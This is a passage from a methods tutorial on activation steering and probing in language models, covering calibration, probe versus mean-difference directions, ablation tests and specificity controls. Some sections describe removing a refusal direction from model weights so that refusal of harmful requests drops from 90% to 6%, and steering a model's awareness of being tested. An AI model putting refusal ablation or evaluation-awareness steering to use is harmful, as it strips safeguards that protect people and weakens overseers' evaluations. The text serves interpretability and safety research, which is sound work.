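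AUROC is a good first check, but the researcher has to compute it separately for steered and unsteered texts. In the lie-detector example, it is 0.998 in each condition, but pooling the two lowers it to 0.94 because some unsteered honest texts score above steered lies. Ghinassi and colleagues found a similar problem when they pooled question types of different difficulty. For one method, the pooled AUROC was 0.698, compared with an average of 0.656 across the types.

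A second check is to refit the curve that converts scores to probabilities, using fresh, labelled steered texts. With equal numbers of lies and honest texts, the ideal curve in the original example is $\sigma(4s)$ before steering and $\sigma(4s + 12)$ after. The slope is still 4, so the classes are as well separated as before, and only the offset has changed. If the class averages had moved closer together, the slope would be smaller. A negative slope means the classifier now ranks texts backwards. Ghinassi and colleagues found a negative slope for agreement among Gemini's answers to audio questions, where more agreement meant a lower chance of being right.

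This check needs enough labels, and they must come from a source other than the classifier. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto had about 100 examples for each fit. Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, but isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Small test sets also inflate ECE. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance, so a large part of the remaining 0.135 may be noise.

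Random pushes of equal size also help here. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses them to test whether leaving the natural range is enough to flip a model's answers. If a random push also lowers the lie detector's detection rate from 98% to 60%, a change in honesty isn't needed to explain much of a similar drop under steering. But a random push hardly moves a classifier's score at the edited layer, so this control can reveal problems caused by the size of the push but can't reproduce the uniform shift of 3. Shih and colleagues address size more directly by rescaling the steering vector to match a natural change in the activations and testing whether it still works.

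To test a claim about calibration, the researcher should fit a separate temperature $T$ for the unsteered and steered models on validation questions, then compare the rescaled models on test questions. Choosing $T$, the layer or the steering strength on the test questions would give an unfair advantage. If the steered model still has a better Brier score, steering did something that a single rescaling could not. It may not have added information about individual answers, though. It may, for example, have corrected overconfidence in law and underconfidence in chemistry, which one temperature can't do.

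None of these checks can rule out a real change that is the same for every text. Suppose steering reduces a model's awareness of being tested by the same amount on test prompts and ordinary prompts. The AUROC for telling the two apart stays the same, and refitting the curve puts the whole change into the offset, as it would for a threshold that no longer fits.

To distinguish the two, the researcher needs evidence from outside the classifier, such as how often the model mentions being tested. Suppose the model does this on 20% of unsteered prompts with a score of $-1$ and on 70% of those with a score of 2. If steering moves prompts from 2 to $-1$ and the rate falls to about 20%, the score still predicts behaviour as it did before. If the rate stays at 70%, the score no longer predicts behaviour in the same way.

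## Does a direction that reads a property also control it?

Researchers often train a probe to detect a property and then steer along the probe's direction. This assumes that the direction that best predicts the property also best changes it. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this, and in the largest comparisons so far the two directions have usually differed.

### Why prediction and control can part

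Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is the text's formality plus an honesty signal, which is +1 for honest texts and −1 for lies. The second is just the formality. If formality varies widely, the first number alone is a poor guide to honesty. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves only the honesty signal, so a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ classifies every text correctly.

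If honest texts and lies are equally formal on average, the mean difference is $(2, 0)$. Steering along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, even though the second is unrelated to honesty. The probe uses the second number only to correct the first for formality. But if later layers use the second number to measure formality, they will process the steered text as if it were less formal.

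The Fisher discriminant is the general version of this probe:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much the entries vary, separately and together, among texts of the same class. If both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

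The covariance of all the texts together is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive texts. Multiplying it by the discriminant gives

$$\Sigma_h\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,d'^2\big)\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $d'$ is the separation of the two classes along the discriminant. The bracket is a single number, so the result points along the mean difference. The discriminant is a recipe for extracting the signal from noisy activations, while the mean difference describes how the activations change with the signal. The two have the same direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but otherwise they usually differ.

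### Between the best probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The covariance matters most when $\lambda$ is small, so the direction starts close to the discriminant and approaches the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. For real models $\lambda$ must be positive, because $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than activation entries. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry.

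The honesty example from the first section had a mean difference of $(3, 4)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 2, so $\tau = 2.5$. Its family looks like this:

| $\lambda$ | Unit direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.95, 0.32) | 35° | 0.995 |
| $\tau$ | (0.81, 0.58) | 17° | 0.991 |
| $10\tau$ | (0.64, 0.77) | 3° | 0.983 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.60, 0.80) | 0° | 0.981 |

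The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker measured probing performance by AUROC on held-out texts. They measured steering's effect on truthfulness by the change in the true answer's likelihood relative to that of the most likely false answer, and its effect on sentiment by the change in the odds of positive over negative words.

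A direction could win such a contest just by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the average change in next-word predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of neutral sentences, $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the predictions without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This makes the comparison much fairer, but two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task's text by different amounts.

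Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. This held in all six combinations of model and concept.

For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21%, 25% and 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference in the three models. Geometry explains much of this gap. The probe direction's cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as the push along the mean difference. If only the component along the mean difference changes behaviour, the probe direction should have 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect.

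Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. They treated every direction within one standard error of the best as tied with it, and asked whether the tied group for steering lay further towards the mean difference than the tied group for probing. It did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the groups overlapped in four of those. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference hardly steered the model. The pattern is consistent, but the 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations.

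It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers better than the mean difference. For sentiment it did at first, but the probe had read 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and an unfinished sentence. When both used the same text, most of the gain disappeared:

| Model | Gain over the mean difference, different texts | Gain, same text |
|---|---|---|
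| LLaMA | 31% | 3% |
| Qwen | 56% | 31% |
| Gemma | 27% | −1% |

The gain also depended on the layer and on whether the researchers added the direction or rotated the activation towards it. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction beat the mean difference by the required 10% in the main setting, but some did at other layers.

A third concept fits the pattern less well. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions to make them say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering with the mean difference raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Steering with the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma.

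They also used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to transfer directions from one model to another. After the transfer, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. The map fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the steering loss.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, tested ten models on 15 tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". They compared directions built from activations with directions built from gradients, which describe how a small change in an activation or a weight would change the model's prediction. The mean difference of activations was the best detector, but gradient-based directions changed the predictions more. Averaging activation gradients instead of activations roughly doubled the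 effect on predictions, though most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers didn't select a layer for each task.

The mean difference worked better for steering in one study and for detection in the other. These results are compatible because the studies compared it with different methods. Sadeghi and Becker used probes that adjust for covariance, while Drechsel and Herbold used gradients. Timing may also contribute to the difference, since activations show whether the word is "he" or "she" only after it appears, but steering has to act before then.

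### A distinction that Gemma represents but steering does not exploit

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the distinction in behavioural economics between open and settled losses. People tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fallen share they still hold, than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and used 756 of them to compute a mean difference at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B.

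The direction generalised well to new prompts. The settled version had the higher projection in 91.1% of 756 validation pairs and in 26 of 28 pairs that another model, DeepSeek, wrote. The direction was less accurate, at 80.6%, on 324 pairs of prompts that asked the model to make a risky choice.

Walsh and Barkett then steered Gemma on those prompts, which it answered with a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level of 1 to 5. They used strengths from −50 to +150, where positive values push towards "settled". The median change was zero for both answers at every strength. The average bet rose in both directions, by 12 francs at −50 and by 7 to 15 francs at the positive strengths.

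The researchers argue that even a weak push would have produced a reversal when they flipped its sign. This isn't convincing because an effect too small to see would show no visible reversal either, and they report no confidence intervals. The natural gap between settled and open prompts was 137 on this set, so +150 was a reasonable test, but −50 covered only about a third of the gap. They also edited a single layer at the last token, so later layers could still use the original wording from earlier tokens. The null result therefore applies only to this particular edit.

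Some evidence suggests, however, that Gemma made little use of the distinction. When asked directly whether each outcome was settled or open, it answered correctly 52% of the time, close to guessing. Steering by +100 raised the share of outcomes it labeled settled only from 14% to 20%. This test is only a rough check because it used a slightly different version of the direction and some prompts contained the instruction twice.

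An increase of one standard deviation in the projection was associated with a bet 84 francs larger. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompt, such as its topic and the amount of money at stake, the difference was 5 francs and not statistically significant. The projection onto a direction can therefore predict behaviour across prompts because both depend on what the prompts contain.

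### Sufficiency and necessity

A steering edit can change the model's answer by changing its representation of honesty, or without involving that representation. The prompt also affects the answer in several ways, so the model may represent honesty even though its answer depends on other information.

Steering tests whether a direction is *sufficient* for a behaviour, meaning that increasing the activation's component along it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests whether the direction is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour stops or becomes rarer when that component is removed. Both results hold only for the models, prompts and strengths tested.

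| Steering changes behaviour | Ablation changes behaviour | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction can control the behaviour, and the model seems to depend on it. |
| Yes | No | A push can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it another way. |
| No | Yes | The model may need the component without responding to more of it, or ablation may have caused general damage. |
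| No | No | There is no evidence of control by this direction. |

In a small experiment from April 2026, one researcher tested detection, steering and removal separately for refusal and sycophancy. At layer 12 of Llama-3, both the mean difference and a logistic probe detected sycophancy with a held-out AUROC of at least 0.91. Steering against either direction reduced sycophancy steadily as the strength increased. Removing the mean difference also reduced it, but removing the probe's direction had no detectable effect.

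A researcher who stopped after the first two tests would have had no reason to prefer one direction to the other. The failed removal suggests that sycophantic behaviour doesn't depend on that one direction, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is independent of the model's representation of sycophancy. As the toy example and the concept erasure results showed, removing a probe's direction usually leaves a difference between the class averages along other directions, so later layers may still be able to detect the property.

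For refusal in Gemma-2, the pattern was reversed. Removing the probe's direction reduced refusal, while removing the mean difference raised it by 3 percentage points. The researcher thought this happened because the mean difference mostly reflected some other feature that varied within each class. After the researcher excluded the largest axis of that variation and recomputed the direction, removing the new direction lowered refusal by 17 points.

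The experiment covers only four model families and two properties, and the sycophancy result comes from one layer of one model. The researcher also proposed a rule for predicting which direction to remove, but set its cut-off using the same data. The results justify testing removal separately, but do not establish how often detection, steering and removal lead to different conclusions.

### Why a failed removal is not decisive

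A model can restore a signal after a researcher removes it. Suppose an early component writes a refusal signal of 1, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 0.5. A later component normally writes nothing, but writes 0.9 when the signal is missing. Removing the early signal leaves refusal unchanged, even though the model was using that signal before the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence of such backup components in language models.

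Later layers can also rebuild the signal from the prompt, since attention lets them read earlier tokens. Ablating the direction at every layer and token stops the model from restoring the signal along that direction. Researchers can also train a new classifier on a later layer after the ablation. If it still detects the property, the removal was incomplete, and unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the signal.

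A successful removal can also be misleading evidence that a direction controls a property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that removal methods based on a probe can leave some of the concept behind and, in the worst case, destroy all the features the model needs for its task. If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing, the researcher should check that the model still answers ordinary questions normally and that removing a random direction doesn't also stop it from refusing.

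### Behaviour can return while the edit remains

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built ablation into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a unit refusal direction $u$, full ablation replaces each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = W - u u^\top W,$$

so no layer can write along $u$ any more. They did this for the three Llama models and used a partial version for the other two. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%.

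The researchers then continued training the ablated models on ordinary data. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, about 0.1% of which were refusals, the refusal rate rose to 61%, which undid 69% of the ablation's effect on average. The same training raised the refusal rate only from 90% to 94% in models without the ablation. After reinforcement learning with a different dataset, the ablated models' refusal rate was only 7%.

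Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in 20 runs, which also included edits for shorter answers, so reversal does not seem to explain why the behaviour returned. The amount of behaviour that returned also had no significant correlation with how far the weights had recovered along the edited direction ($r = 0.23$, $p = 0.32$).

An intact edit is therefore poor evidence that the change in behaviour persists. Someone who inspected only the refusal direction in the weights would have expected these models to keep complying with harmful requests. The fine-tuning study in the section on histograms found the opposite mismatch, with models that still represented harmfulness but refused less often.

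Glass and colleagues suggest that the models learned to refuse through another mechanism, but they did not identify one. They measured the weights, not the activations. Training changed the weights along $u$ more than along random directions, mostly in a new pattern, so a small new contribution might have restored some of the refusal signal. Ablating $u$ again in the retrained models would help settle this, because if refusal fell again, the models would still depend on that direction.

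*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) used a fixed harmfulness probe as a signal to train the representations of models that lacked a refusal mechanism. The activations moved across the probe's boundary, but the answers stayed largely harmful and the harmfulness feature remained linearly readable.

### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues warn that an edit can change behaviour through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output doesn't depend on the first number, so it is causally disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. The third normally carries the input to the output.

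Now take the direction $u = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. It passes all three tests:

- **Detection.** The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, so it reveals the input exactly.
- **Steering.** With $x = 1$, adding $2\sqrt{2}\,u$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output rises from 1 to 5.
- **Removal.** Ablating $u$ gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0.

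The direction reads the input from one number and controls the output through another, but neither number is part of the path the network normally uses. So even a direction that is both sufficient and necessary in these tests may not be the one the model ordinarily uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Their sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to, so the correct next word is "Mary". They used activation patching, which copies all or part of an activation from one run into another, and trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would shift the model's preference from "Mary" to "John". On their scale, 0% means no effect and 100% means that the preference disappears on average. Patching the learned direction scored 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activation scored −8%. Patching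 only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output scored 13.5%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such effects occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural differences between activations will often have components that later weights ignore, and that a direction that includes such components can still be a genuine distributed representation. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed at most 4.2% of predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component that shifts the preference by about half matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

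Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of patching only the readable part would reject the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees is faithful. They calculate that changing the input from 1 to 5 this way raises the output only to 1.8, but they use a vector of length 0.45. Patching requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling theirs to that length gives the full output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the toy network's output depends on only one combination of the three numbers. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, and the example isn't evidence against using the test in larger ones.

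They also point out that the "normal route" in the toy network depends on the axes used to describe it, a point that is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes can give the illusory direction the role of the faithful one, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also expect fewer of these problems in the residual stream, where most steering takes place. There, the learned direction scored 140.7%, and its readable part still scored 127.5%.

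Replacing the whole residual stream at that point scored 123.6%, less than replacing one direction within it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

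The toy network shows the same arithmetic. Replacing all three numbers to change the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4. Patching the third number alone also raises it by 4, as does patching along $(1, 1, 0)$. Patching along the remaining perpendicular direction, $(1, -1, 0)$, lowers it by 4, so the effects of the three separate patches add up to 4.

Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours parts that the rest of the activation normally opposes. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction at the last state before the output to switch the model's completion of a film review between "great" and "terrible". It moved the model's preference three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across their experiments, training the direction to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess.

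The whole-state effect is a useful reference for steering too. It is how much the answer changes when a researcher replaces a dishonest run's entire activation at the steered layer and token with one from a matched honest run. If steering changes the answer three times as much as this replacement does, the larger effect is not better evidence that the model normally uses the honesty direction to choose its answer.

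## When behaviour changes, is it the claimed property that changed?

Suppose an honesty vector reduces the falsehoods in a model's answers, and random vectors of the same length do not. Even if the honesty vector also passes the tests of sufficiency and necessity, it could work through another difference between the honest and dishonest examples, such as caution or formality. Random vectors capture none of those differences, so the comparison shows that something in the contrast between the examples matters, but not which part.

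### Comparing a vector with its rival

A stricter control is a vector for a neighbouring property, built in the same way. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, call this the competing-target test. They apply it to two ethical theories. For Kantian deontology, an act is right or wrong depending on the rule behind it, while for act utilitarianism only the resulting welfare counts. For each theory, they compared a model's activations when it was told to apply that theory with its activations when it was asked neutrally for a decision and reasons. The resulting vector therefore mixes the request to apply an ethical theory at all with the request to apply that particular one.

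Another language model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory. If $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score of answers steered with the utilitarian vector, and so on, the specificity of the pair is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\,\big].$$

Suppose both vectors only make answers sound more like moral philosophy, and the Kantian one is stronger. It raises both scores by 0.3, while the utilitarian one raises both by 0.2. Each vector raises its own theory's score much more than a random vector does. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.1 more than the utilitarian vector does, but the utilitarian vector raises the utilitarian score by 0.1 less than the Kantian vector does, so $S$ is zero.

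Xu and Sun also tested whether they could rule out a useful difference. They set the limit at 1/12, or half a point on their six-point scoring scheme. The table shows $S$ for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first two columns of results cover 32 moral dilemmas that were not used to build the vectors, and the other two cover eight. "Natural size" is the length of the average activation change that the instruction itself produces.

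| Model | Written instructions | Theory vectors, main strength | Theory vectors, twice natural size | Tone vectors, twice natural size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OLMo | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Written instructions separated the theories almost completely. In a dilemma about a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both theories. A Kantian instruction moved the scores to 1.00 and 0.00, while the two steering vectors left both at 0.83.

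The geometry of the vectors explains much of this. The two theory vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90. They can be written as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is the part they share and $d$ is the part that distinguishes them. If the vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, $d$ accounts for $(1-c)/2$ of each vector's squared length, which here is only 5% to 8%. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the activation change from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.5, did pass the test.

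However, "interchangeable" overstates the result. The main steering strength was a sixth to a half of the natural size, and the vectors barely changed either score, so they were bound to look alike. At twice the natural size, the data could not rule out a useful difference in Llama or Qwen, and the difference in OLMo exceeded the limit. Even there, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it further. Random vectors also lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score, so a general disturbance can look like a small move towards Kantianism.

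### A push towards one answer

A vector can also raise accuracy by making the model give one answer more often. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct labels whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The model accepted that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob", and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set.

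Their vector was the mean difference between contradictions the model got right and those it got wrong. The model gets a contradiction right by writing "contradiction" and wrong by writing "entailment", so the vector contains the choice of label as well as any reasoning that led to it. Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16, only on contradiction problems, raised accuracy on them to 100%, the same score a program would get by always printing "contradiction".

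Cross-Rule Transfer (CRT) tests whether a steering vector pushes the model towards one label even when that label is wrong. The researcher finds related problems that the model already answers correctly at least 95% of the time and whose correct answer is the label the vector doesn't favour. The researcher then steers the model on all of them and counts how many answers switch to the favoured label. Ordinary checks for side effects can miss this problem, because a trivia question never calls for a label such as "contradiction".

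On 500 valid entailments, steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model called 298 of them contradictions, up from 2.

The output step shows how this can happen. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final activation by that token's weight vector. If steering adds $\alpha v$ just before this step, the advantage of "contradiction" over "entailment" changes by

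$$\alpha\, v \cdot (w_{\text{contradiction}} - w_{\text{entailment}}).$$

This is the score-change identity again, with the output weights as the classifier, so the output scores shift by the same amount for every problem. The formula is only approximate for this experiment because three layers and a normalisation step follow layer 13.

Yuan and Vlachos therefore compared steering with adding a constant of 3 directly to the target label's logit. On three other reasoning tests, both interventions gave Llama accuracies of 50%, 29% and 46%, compared with 50%, 71% and 54% without steering. On each test, the accuracies with and without intervention add up to 100% because the model went from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". The match between steering and the added constant is weak evidence that the interventions are similar, since any two methods that always produce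 the same answer have the same accuracy. Yuan and Vlachos had also chosen the constant to match the shift that steering produced.

Better evidence comes from applying the vector at different points in the model's output. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Applying the vector only at the label's token produced the full improvement, while applying it only during the reasoning produced none.

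The results for weaker steering conflict. According to the text, no strength fixes contradictions without damaging entailments. But a table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and 68% at 1.5, the strength used in the CRT test. The table's unsteered accuracy, 69.6%, matches the mixed benchmark, so the 100% seems to cover both labels.

Even so, the vector might only shift the logits toward one label. Suppose the "entailment" logit exceeds the "contradiction" logit by 4 on valid entailments and by 2 on contradictions, so the unsteered model always answers "entailment". A constant shift of 3 toward "contradiction" makes every answer correct, while a shift of 5 makes every answer "contradiction". The smaller shift works like moving a badly placed decision threshold. Comparing weak steering with equally small constant shifts in the logits would show whether the vector did anything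 more.

Yuan and Vlachos ran a proper CRT test on only this one small model, because the other candidate, a Qwen model, started at 45.2% on the entailments. They also don't report the cosine between their vector and the label direction.

In a third model, a version of DeepSeek, steering raised accuracy on one balanced test from 0% to 100%. Before steering, almost none of the model's answers were in a readable format. The paper concludes that the vector forced the expected format and label. But forcing a single label would score only 50% on a balanced test, so the steered model must have distinguished between the two kinds of problem. Steering may have fixed the format and revealed an ability the model already had.

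Shih and colleagues tested for label effects by giving a model two arbitrary labels and swapping which one stood for the right answer. If $g_0$ and $g_1$ are the changes that steering causes in the advantage of label 0 under the two assignments, then $(g_0 - g_1)/2$ is the part that follows the right answer, and $(g_0 + g_1)/2$ is the part tied to the label itself. Steering that only raised the advantage of label 0 by 1 would give values of 0 and 1, respectively. The measured values were $-0.32$ and $-1.09$ in Qwen, and $-0.25$ and $0.23$ in Llama. So the steering vectors, which came from tasks such as translation, did not carry a general signal for "the correct answer". The test is demanding because the answers in the original tasks were words, not arbitrary labels.

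The idea behind CRT also applies to sycophancy. A vector meant to reduce it should make a model correct a user who is wrong and still agree with one who is right. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested this on 64 facts, with one prompt per fact in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. It used two models and two ways of scoring the preference for the correct answer. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model disagree with the user whether or not the user was right.

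### Other vectors of the same size

Shih and colleagues also compared vectors of equal length. Their prompts contained ten worked examples, such as "dog" paired with "perro", followed by a new word. In scrambled prompts, the examples had the wrong outputs. The researchers built a steering vector from correct prompts and tested whether adding it to scrambled ones restored the right answer.

They measured how much the vector increased the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. Each model did one task, with 64 new prompts:

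| Vector added, all at the same length | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| The task's steering vector | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| The natural activation change for the same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
| The average natural change on other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| A steering vector for another task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| A random vector | −0.316 | 0.175 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector had much effect. In Qwen, three comparison vectors did at least as well as the task's own. Two of them came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, so they carry information about that task, and their success isn't evidence against specificity. The third, the vector for another task, is the relevant comparison. Its 95% interval (0.505 to 0.841) overlaps that of the task's own vector (0.384 to 0.720), so the data show that a vector for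 another task can work about as well, but not that it worked better. Perhaps both vectors made Qwen rely less on the scrambled examples, which would help with either task.

The steering vectors were also unnaturally large, at 26 times the median natural change in Llama and 77 times in Qwen. When scaled down to the natural size, they scored 0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen. These results don't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen, because the tasks, layers and steering strengths differed between the two models. The researchers had also chosen settings in which steering worked well.

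A much broader study, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), found clear differences between learned and random directions. It tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. Raj chose the layer and steering strength on separate data, then measured how much steering changed the probability of the intended answer to two-option questions. Learned directions raised that probability by an average of 12.4 percentage points over 109 settings. Three kinds of control averaged close to zero: random vectors of the same length, random vectors that disturbed unrelated text equally, and vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled.

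The averages make the controls look weaker than they were. Half of the settings aim to increase a behaviour and half to reduce it. If every disturbance lowers refusal by 5 points, the drop counts as a loss of 5 in one half and a gain of 5 in the other, so the average is zero. Comparisons within each setting avoid this problem. The learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in 96% of settings when the controls were vectors of equal length, 84% when they caused equal disturbance, and 73% when they used shuffled labels.

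Shuffling the labels can also produce controls that are too similar to the original vector. A researcher shuffles by reversing each pair of examples with probability one half before averaging the differences. If all pairs differ along exactly the same line, the shuffled vector, once rescaled, is either the original or its exact opposite. Real pairs vary more than that, but Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of the shuffled vectors for their anti-flattery direction had a cosine above 0.5 with it. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four had cosines above 0.8. Their larger effects are weak evidence against specificity, because they are nearly the same vector as the original. Shuffled vectors that point the opposite way also pull the average of the controls towards zero.

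Raj also steered with each behaviour's vector and measured the other six behaviours. At a fixed relative strength, the average effect on another behaviour was at most about 4 points at any of the seven depths tested. This is some evidence that the vectors are specific, though the strengths differed from those used for the 12.4-point result. Specificity was also easier to show here, because most of the seven behaviours have less in common than two ethical theories do.

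### Damage that looks like success

Steering can also improve a score by damaging the text. Suppose 40 of 100 answers contain a falsehood, and steering turns half of all answers into gibberish. Gibberish asserts nothing, so only about 20 answers still contain a falsehood. The rate falls to about 20% overall but stays at about 40% among the readable answers. The researcher should report both rates, along with the share of unreadable answers. The rate among readable answers can mislead on its own if steering is more likely to break answers that contain falsehoods than those that don't.

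Less extreme damage can shift a score too. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a single random direction lowered the rate of story events classed as social by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the higher strength, the rate was 33.9 points higher with the learned direction added than with the random one, and 24.9 points lower with it subtracted. Compared with no steering, adding the learned direction raised the rate by about 26 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by about 33. The choice of baseline therefore changes whether adding or subtracting appears to work better, although both effects are far larger than the random direction's.

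Like Sadeghi and Becker, Luo and colleagues matched vectors by their effect on neutral text rather than by length. With this matching, random directions in Qwen3-14B had on average 26.5% of the anti-flattery vector's effect. Reversing the anti-flattery vector reversed its effect, from 4.23 to $-3.90$ on their scale, whereas the effect of a general disturbance would not change sign.

In medical models, the disturbance from adding any vector can account for the whole result. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 20 random vectors with vectors of the same size chosen for classifying pneumonia on chest X-rays. For one model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors performed within or close to the range of the random vectors with a fixed decision threshold.

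A score that rises whichever way the researcher steers suggests that steering damages the model, as with the error rates in the section on calibration. In Raj's tests with free-form answers, the average hallucination score was 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. With the same settings, perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on a set of maths problems fell by 10 percentage points.

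A researcher can sometimes test a rival explanation directly. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a steering vector made a model use more analogies in its explanations, but it might have done so just by simplifying the model's language. The vector also increased analogies on creative-writing prompts that didn't invite them, and the answers grew from 49 to 57 tokens and stayed fluent. This makes general simplification a less likely explanation.

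### When the judge shares the flaw

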